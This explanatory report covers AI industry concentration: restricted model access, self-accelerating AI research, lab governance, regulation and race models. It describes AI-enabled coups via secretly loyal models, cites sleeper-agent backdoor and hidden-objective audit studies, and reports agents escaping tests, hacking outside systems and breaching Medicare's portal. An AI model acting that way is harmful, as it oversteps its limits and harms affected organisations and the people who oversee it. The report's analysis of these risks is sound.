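A developer can also keep its strongest model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all paying customers but gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at cybersecurity tasks, only to about a dozen partners in its Project Glasswing programme. It restricted Mythos Preview because a model that helps companies find flaws in their own software can also help attackers find them. Releasing it to defenders first gives them time to fix the flaws.

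Other developers restrict access for more ordinary reasons. Google offers the Deep Think version of Gemini only on paid plans, a much smaller barrier because anyone willing to pay can use it.

Even a justified restriction can give the partners an advantage. A software company with early access can secure its products before a smaller competitor does, and may sell that security to customers. The OECD expects large companies in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance to benefit. It adds that fear of attacks could lead customers to buy AI and security software from the same supplier, which would make that supplier harder to leave.

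Besanson suggests three signs that a restriction is really about safety: the developer explains its purpose in advance, includes everyone with a comparable need, even competitors, and publishes the conditions for a wider release. He judges that Anthropic met all three in April 2026, because it had explained the programme, included Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broad release once safeguards were ready.

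He also argues that the advantage lasts as long as the developer withholds the model, because competition between publicly available models doesn't affect it. This argument again leaves out competing suppliers. If another developer releases an equally capable model, the first developer's partners lose their advantage, and the security reason for the restriction weakens.

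## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a lead permanent?

A developer that keeps its best model from customers can still use it to build the next one. The next model should be better at the same work, so a developer that is ahead could use its lead to get further ahead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. AI already makes researchers at the leading companies much more productive, but probably not enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Whether progress ever does so will depend largely on how far good research can make up for a shortage of chips.

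### How strong is the loop so far?

Building a better model takes ideas, code, experiments and people who can interpret the results. AI now writes most of the code and does some of the rest. When a better model arrives, the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, so its research workforce improves almost at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could do the work of millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors.

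The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

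METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code would raise researchers' productivity. If coding took a share β of their time before AI, and they now produce M times as much code, their productivity rises by a factor of M^β under one standard formula. With β = 0.5 and M = 8, that factor is 2.8. METR's other formulas also gave more than 2, but all the formulas assume that the code is as good and as concise as before. If the same job now takes twice as many lines, M is 4 and the factor in the first formula falls to 2.

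AI has sped up researchers' own work more than it has sped up research as a whole. Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, and human review of code became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it.

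Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude is weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, and a judge model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

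OpenAI's researchers also still direct much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and people still set the priorities. The human share is shrinking quickly, though. Chan and colleagues note that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

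The loop can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research to produce the next one at least as quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates what this would take, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On its figures, doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Those points must then double research effort again, so each point must increase it by about 15 per cent.

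Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become at least nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues add that the productivity gain per point has been rising, so the loop may still reach the threshold.

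Anthropic's essay describes three possible futures. Progress may stall, AI may do most of the research while people choose its direction, or models may design their successors by themselves. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading for the second, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. Progress could accelerate a great deal before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

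### A lead in time and a lead in capability

Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one started six months earlier. The leader stays six months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is also always twice as capable as the follower, so its lead doesn't grow in either time or relative capability.

If progress accelerates, the lead in capability grows even though the lead in time doesn't. If the first four doublings of capability take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, a developer's capability t months after it starts is 12/(12 − t) times its starting level.

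| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 1.60 | 5 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 1.78 | 9 |

After 11.25 months, the leader is 16 times as capable as when it started, while the follower is not yet twice as capable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small gap in technical skill between developers could lead to a large gap in power.

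The formula gives the leader infinite capability after a year, so something would have to stop the acceleration before then. If both developers hit a limit at 16 times their starting level, the follower would reach it six months after the leader, and the ratio would fall back to one. Acceleration therefore can't make a lead permanent if both developers stay on the same path. The leader would have to use the few months while it is ahead to lengthen the gap or stop the follower.

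### What would change the time gap?

More computing power would extend a leader's lead. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. On that basis, OpenAI's roughly 50 per cent advantage over Anthropic in computing power at the end of 2025 would have made its research only about 20 per cent faster than Anthropic's, if both companies used the same share of their computing power for research.

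Growth in computing power also helps developers that start late. In the same scenario, a developer that starts a year after the leader, but has equal computing power at any given date, has four times what the leader had at the same stage. It can therefore follow the leader's path with an eighth of its computing power, where the leader needed half. If it also used half, it could cover the path about twice as fast and partly catch up without copying anything. A follower with much less computing power than the leader would lose this benefit.

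Leaders also have research methods that others don't know about. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it keeps finding "compute multipliers", ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Two fourfold multipliers together would cut the computing needed to one sixteenth. Anthropic called this advantage hard to replicate, but it was selling shares at the time, and the advantage lasts only while the methods stay secret. Researchers take what they know to their next employer, and publishing a paper gives every follower the idea at once. The leaders' money and chips help them hire and keep researchers, but some still leave.

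A developer can also try to stop its models from helping rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at helping people build frontier models, and that users would not see when this happened. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but backed down after researchers protested. Jeremy Howard, one of the critics, argued that a leader worried about runaway progress should instead give everyone else its best model and not use it for frontier research itself.

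Withholding a model altogether would also prevent distillation, which has helped some followers stay within months of the leaders. But the leader would then earn no revenue from the model to spend on more chips, so it would have to believe that using the model for AI research was worth more than selling access to it.

A leak could close the gap at once, however large it had become, at least for a rival with enough chips to run the stolen model. The leader in the last row of the table is nine times as capable as its follower, but its advantage comes from a model stored in files that someone could copy. Faster progress would give a thief more to gain from stealing the latest model, so security would matter more to a leader than it does now.

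### Can software progress feed on itself?

A software intelligence explosion would be AI progress that keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that automating AI research could cause one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden then modelled how far it might go.

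The argument depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress slows if r is below 1, because each improvement adds too little research labour to make up for this, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months if AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

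With these values, progress accelerates less than in the previous table's example. If research speed is proportional to research effort, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 89 per cent at r = 1.2 and 72 per cent at r = 1.9. The next table uses software as the measure of capability and assumes in every case that the two developers are six months apart and the first doubling takes six months.

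| Case | Months until the leader reaches 16 times its start | Leader's capability relative to the follower's at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 24 | 2.0 |
| r = 1.2 | 20.4 | 2.6 |
| r = 1.9 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Each doubling takes half as long | 11.25 | 9.0 |

Even at r = 1.9, a six-month lead produces a 4.5-fold gap, which is much smaller than in the most dramatic case but could still matter a great deal.

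A newer estimate makes it harder to say whether r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways. Models must learn to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. They must also do more research per chip, or a fixed number of chips can't supply enough automated researchers. Both returns have to be above 1, and Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for learning more tasks and 1.07 for doing more research per chip.

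Because 1.07 is so close to the threshold, an explosion occurred in only 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, which differ by about a factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, so 49 per cent isn't the overall probability of an explosion.

### Do experiments need more chips?

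AI researchers test ideas by training models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. The disagreement is mainly about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu combine computing power K and labour L into research effort

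F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on computing power. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows and computing power doesn't, with γ = 0.5.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
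| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is above 1, careful researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and an explosion is possible if ideas don't become too hard to find. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many automated researchers there are. At σ = 0.5, for example, it can at most double.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all computing power equally, σ was 2.58. But small experiments may not show what works in the largest models, and those models keep growing. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could run, σ was about zero, so the same 27 observations can support either side.

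The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A change in this ratio over the years could have badly distorted the second result.

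*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides newer evidence that better research can save computing power. In the study, 20 models and 24 human experts worked on a set of eight research problems, with 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

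If this carried over to frontier research, AI could partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the quality of the models' final results has not accelerated similarly; it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback that fit on a single chip, so the test can't show whether small experiments reliably predict results for the largest models.

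Progress also faces other limits that extra researchers can't easily remove. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as AI removes others. Some better algorithms may pay off only in larger training runs, so a developer with a fixed number of chips would stop benefiting from them. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, so a developer could not retrain from scratch for each doubling in the example above, where the fourth takes 0.75 months. It would have to keep improving one model or find much faster ways to train.

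### What would a decisive lead take?

Most commercial advantages depend on customers for data or revenue, and a newly ordered data centre may take years to arrive. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up AI research inside its own data centres, and benefit from each improvement almost immediately. Even customers who can easily switch to a rival can slow this research only by taking away the revenue that pays for chips. Competition authorities that watch prices and market shares might not notice the growing lead until the developer releases its model.

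However, the resulting lead might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that businesses pay for. A program can test a faster algorithm in minutes, but a company may need months to find out whether a business plan was good. The leader could therefore have much better coding agents than its rivals and still be only slightly ahead in other work.

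Even a company with far better models in every field would need other people's factories, electricity and chips. Its models might design a new material in a day, but somebody would still have to build the plant to make it. Anthropic's essay makes a similar point about medicine, since nobody, however intelligent, can learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, but they expect power to be spread across many countries if chip making and the rest of industry also accelerate.

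A software lead could matter soonest in cyberspace, where attack and defence consist largely of software. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead there into a decisive one. A company trying to do the same would need enough chips to run its models on a large scale, and would have to act before its rivals caught up or its government stepped in.

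## If early leaders stayed ahead, who would control AI, and could governments still intervene?

If one of today's leading companies stayed ahead for good, whoever can appoint and dismiss its directors would control advanced AI. One man has that power at Meta and SpaceX, two men have it at Alphabet, and a small group of trustees, founders or charity directors has it at Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments could still overrule all of them, but the best-known American cases against dominant technology companies took four to ten years to produce a remedy, and a lasting lead would leave governments with less information and fewer alternatives.

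### Who can overrule the management?

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. None of the five companies below leaves that choice to its ordinary shareholders.

| Company | Chief executive | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust chooses four, the co-founders choose three |
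| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| SpaceX (owner of SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk | Musk |

Founders often keep control by holding shares with ten votes each and selling the public shares with one. If a fraction x of the voting shares carry ten votes, their holders have a majority when

10x > 1 − x, which is the same as x > 1/11.

Holders of ten-vote shares therefore need just over 9 per cent of the voting shares to have a majority of the votes. At Alphabet, Page had 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent in April 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). In June, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31 per cent support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won about 96 per cent without the ten-vote shares, assuming their holders all sided with the board.

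Meta (2026) describes Zuckerberg as its "largest and controlling shareholder". *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts his share of the votes at more than 61 per cent. A similar proposal won 26.5 per cent of the vote in 2026, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least two thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

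Musk held 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes before its share sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, so he could keep control of it even if he held less than half of all votes. He may also run businesses that compete with SpaceX, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

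Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The founders vote through a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, however many shares the company sells. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still involved.

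The trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors, but their power has limits. For one of the trust's four board seats, the board can reject the trustees' choice and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Another of the four was empty in October 2026, so the trust's appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter in force early that month, the chief executive broke ties (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees also have no say in daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop management from releasing a dangerous model, they would have to find directors willing to block it.

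The OpenAI Foundation owned only 26 per cent of OpenAI's commercial arm after its restructuring in October 2025, but it appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety standards. Unless the committee intervenes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

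Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a company they help to run. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

OpenAI's earlier board used its power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about AI safety. But a board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would also need staff and investors to accept its decision.

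### How would a lasting lead weaken outsiders?

Competition limits what any of these people can do, because customers can buy from someone else and governments can compare companies. If the leading company had no close rivals, outsiders would have less influence over it in at least five ways.

**The state would depend on the company's models.** In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws (askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026)). Around the same time, the military used Palantir's Maven system in the war on Iran to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude,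 so the military was apparently relying on a supplier that the defence department was trying to remove.

In August, a federal court ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But the government was able to threaten Anthropic partly because other companies sold good models. Suppose the best model is worth 100 to an army and the next best 90. If the army drops the best supplier, it loses 10 and has the trouble of switching. If the next best is worth only 40, the army loses 60 and has far more reason to accept the supplier's terms.

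An AI company with no close rivals could set or remove limits on how its AI is used as it pleased, and people disagree about whether that would be bad. Anthropic's limits protected Americans from uses of AI that many of them would oppose, but nobody had elected the people who set those limits.

**The company would know more than its regulator.** In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

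OpenAI had close rivals at the time, so competition doesn't prevent such delays. But it does give regulators something to compare. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) how a regulator that can't judge a company's costs can use those of similar companies. It sets the price that company i may charge at the average cost of the others:

p_i = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (n − 1).

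A company then gains nothing by exaggerating its own costs. Regulators could compare safety reports in a similar way. If four developers each report about twenty cases of agents escaping from tests and a fifth reports two, the regulator knows to question the fifth. With only one developer, the regulator would have no other reports for comparison.

**The company could outspend its opponents in politics.** Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group tend to spend too little on a shared cause because each pays the full cost of its own contribution but receives only part of the benefit. If defeating a new law would save the AI industry $10 billion, a company with a fifth of the market would gain $2 billion, and its rivals would get the rest for free. A company with four fifths would gain $8 billion, so it would be willing to spend much more.

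The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm campaign. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. A single dominant company would face no such opposition from within its industry.

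Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that year's elections despite their spending, that groups supporting safety rules did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Companies can also influence politics more quietly, through lobbying and jobs for former officials, and election results show little about how well that works.

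**Savings and growth would depend on the company's success.** Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. A law that reduced its value by a fifth would have cost its shareholders $350 billion, including some people saving for retirement through funds that buy every large company. Because the founders control the votes, shareholders who want the company to change course can't replace the board, but they can sell their shares or press politicians to protect the share price.

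Governments also want the investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Yet many voters don't feel that they benefit. Political Wire reports that, by CNBC's count, Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November. Economic dependence did not stop those communities from voting no, although a national government has more to lose than a town.

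**Most governments would have no supplier at home.** A country that relies on a foreign developer can ban its products, but its people then go without them. Apple put this kind of pressure on Europe when it withheld Siri AI from iPhones there. For now, Europe has alternatives. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, and the Chinese developer of Kimi can't take back models that Europeans have already downloaded. But these models would be a poor substitute if the leader got years ahead instead of months.

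### Are a few large companies easier to regulate?

Concentration also has advantages for a regulator. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips takes years to build, needs as much electricity as a city, and can't move abroad overnight. Because five developers use such a large share of the world's AI computing power, officials who inspected them would cover far more frontier research than officials who inspected fifty small companies. And nobody can inspect everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. (Whether fewer companies would also mean fewer accidents is a separate question.)

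The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The size of a fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which makes fines weak against a company that is growing fast. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about

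3% × $13 billion = $390 million.

Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so this would cost it less than four days' revenue. Restricting its sales would hurt it much more, but would also hurt European customers.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission reached this point about four months after gaining the powers, which is fast for a regulator.

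OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest before a model goes on sale, when a developer could also use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead.

A concentrated industry is easy for its home government to inspect, but may be harder for other governments to inspect. Most of the leaders' data centres are in the United States, where European officials can't enter them at will.

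### How long did earlier interventions take?

American governments have acted against entrenched technology companies before. The outcomes suggest that even a powerful company can lose in court, but that the market may have changed by the time it does.

| Company | Government sues | Remedy | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up takes effect in January 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Court approves a settlement in November 2002 | 4½ years |
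| Google (search) | October 2020 | Court orders remedies in September 2025 | 5 years |

The break-up of AT&T is the clearest case of a government reopening a market that one company had dominated for decades. AT&T ran most of America's telephone network and employed about a million people. The break-up separated its local telephone companies from its long-distance business, so the local companies no longer had a reason to favour AT&T over its rivals. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to under 60 per cent ten years later.

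An earlier case against AT&T ended in a 1956 settlement that kept the company intact but made it license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut newcomers out.

The Microsoft case changed less. The government accused the company of using its Windows monopoly to crush Netscape, whose web browser might have made Windows less important. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000, an appeals court overturned that order, and the settlement required Microsoft to share technical information and stop punishing computer makers that promoted rival software. By then, Microsoft's browser had about 90% of the market and AOL had bought Netscape. Windows remains dominant on desktop computers.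 The case may have made Microsoft more cautious about obstructing its next challenger, Google, but nobody can know what it would have done otherwise.

Google still dominates web search six years after the government sued it, although the remedies in that case have loosened its control over how phone makers distribute AI.

An AI market could change far more in the same time. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise by a factor of

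4^4.5 = 512

during a case as long as Microsoft's. A court could then be ruling on conduct from a period when the company was hundreds of times smaller.

Officials can move faster when a company needs their permission. OpenAI could not easily complete its 2025 restructuring without the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. After nearly a year of talks, they allowed the restructuring on conditions that included the safety committee's power to halt releases. They won these conditions without a trial, but they had that leverage only because OpenAI wanted to change its structure.

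### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The same problem arises in Arthur's model, where a small intervention can change the outcome only while nobody knows which technology will win.

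Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. In this example, a rule brings a benefit of 10 if it turns out right and does harm if it turns out wrong.

| Choice | Chance the rule is right | Harm if wrong | Cost of acting | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early with a rule that is hard to undo | 50% | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Act early with a rule that is easy to undo | 50% | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
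| Wait until the effects are clear | 90% | 5 | 8 | 0.5 |

Waiting gives the government a much better chance of choosing the right rule, but the higher cost of acting late cancels out that benefit. If acting late cost 3 instead of 8, waiting would be the best choice, with an expected gain of 5.5. The argument for acting early on AI therefore depends on how quickly the leaders are becoming harder to challenge. The argument is stronger for computing power, where contracts already run for a decade, than for business customers, many of whom still pay several providers.

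The AT&T break-up shows that late action can work. But AT&T's technology changed slowly, and the company could not use the nine years of litigation to make itself impossible to break up.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a leader that becomes impossible to overrule. They argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. The plotters could be company executives, military officers or a head of government.

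Anyone who seizes power today needs many helpers, and the helpers can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the plotters would no longer need so many people to agree. An AI-enabled coup by the leaders of a company would require roughly these steps:

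1. AI becomes better than human experts at the skills that matter for taking power, such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.
2. A small group has access to such AI while nobody else has anything comparable.
3. The AI obeys that group even when its orders are illegal, either openly or through a secret loyalty built into the model during training.
4. The group gains control of enough physical force, for example because the army has installed AI systems that are secretly loyal to it.
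5. Courts, staff, other companies and the rest of the armed forces fail to notice or stop it in time.

If the five steps were independent and each had an even chance, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). But the steps are not independent, because a group with sole access to vastly better AI would find the later ones easier. The true probability could therefore be much higher. It could also be far lower, because nobody has a good way to estimate how likely any of the steps is.

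A lasting lead matters most for the second step. If followers were only months behind, a group planning a coup would soon face others with similar AI, some of whom would help defend the government. A company that was years ahead would face no such opposition. It also matters how many people can overrule the company's management. Musk and Zuckerberg could replace a board that objected, while executives at Anthropic would have to worry about its trust, and those at OpenAI about its Foundation. But even if leaders had legal control of a company, the engineers who train and run its models might still refuse to cooperate.

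A head of government might not need to own the leading company to control its AI if the managers cooperated or the law forced them to. On this view, Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use and the court ruling against the government were both safeguards. Handing the leading models to the state would remove the danger of private control but increase the danger that a head of government would misuse them.

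Some experiments are relevant to the third step. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which shows that a secret trigger can survive such training. However, inserting flaws into code is far simpler than staying loyal to a plotter through years of varied work.

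Inspectors with enough access may be able to find such loyalties. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed because it could only talk to the model, as customers and most governments do today.

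## Is AI development safer with few leading companies or with many?

In most economic models of an AI race, extra competitors make a disaster more likely, because each company has more reason to hurry. The size of the leader's lead and the reward for coming first can matter as much as the number of companies. But having fewer companies leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake or resist an abuse of power, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles whether this effect is larger than the effect of reduced hurry.

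### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and later papers still build on this model. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

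Say one team has a capability of 0.9 and takes every precaution, so its score is −0.1. Another has a capability of only 0.5 but sets its safety at 0.3, so it scores 0.2 and wins. Its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

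Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

se/μ = 1/n, which is the same as s = μ/(en).

If this formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. Safety falls as n rises because a team in a crowded race probably wouldn't have won with a safer design, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

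The paper also solves a version in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which every team knows the capabilities of all teams. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for six cases.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
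| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

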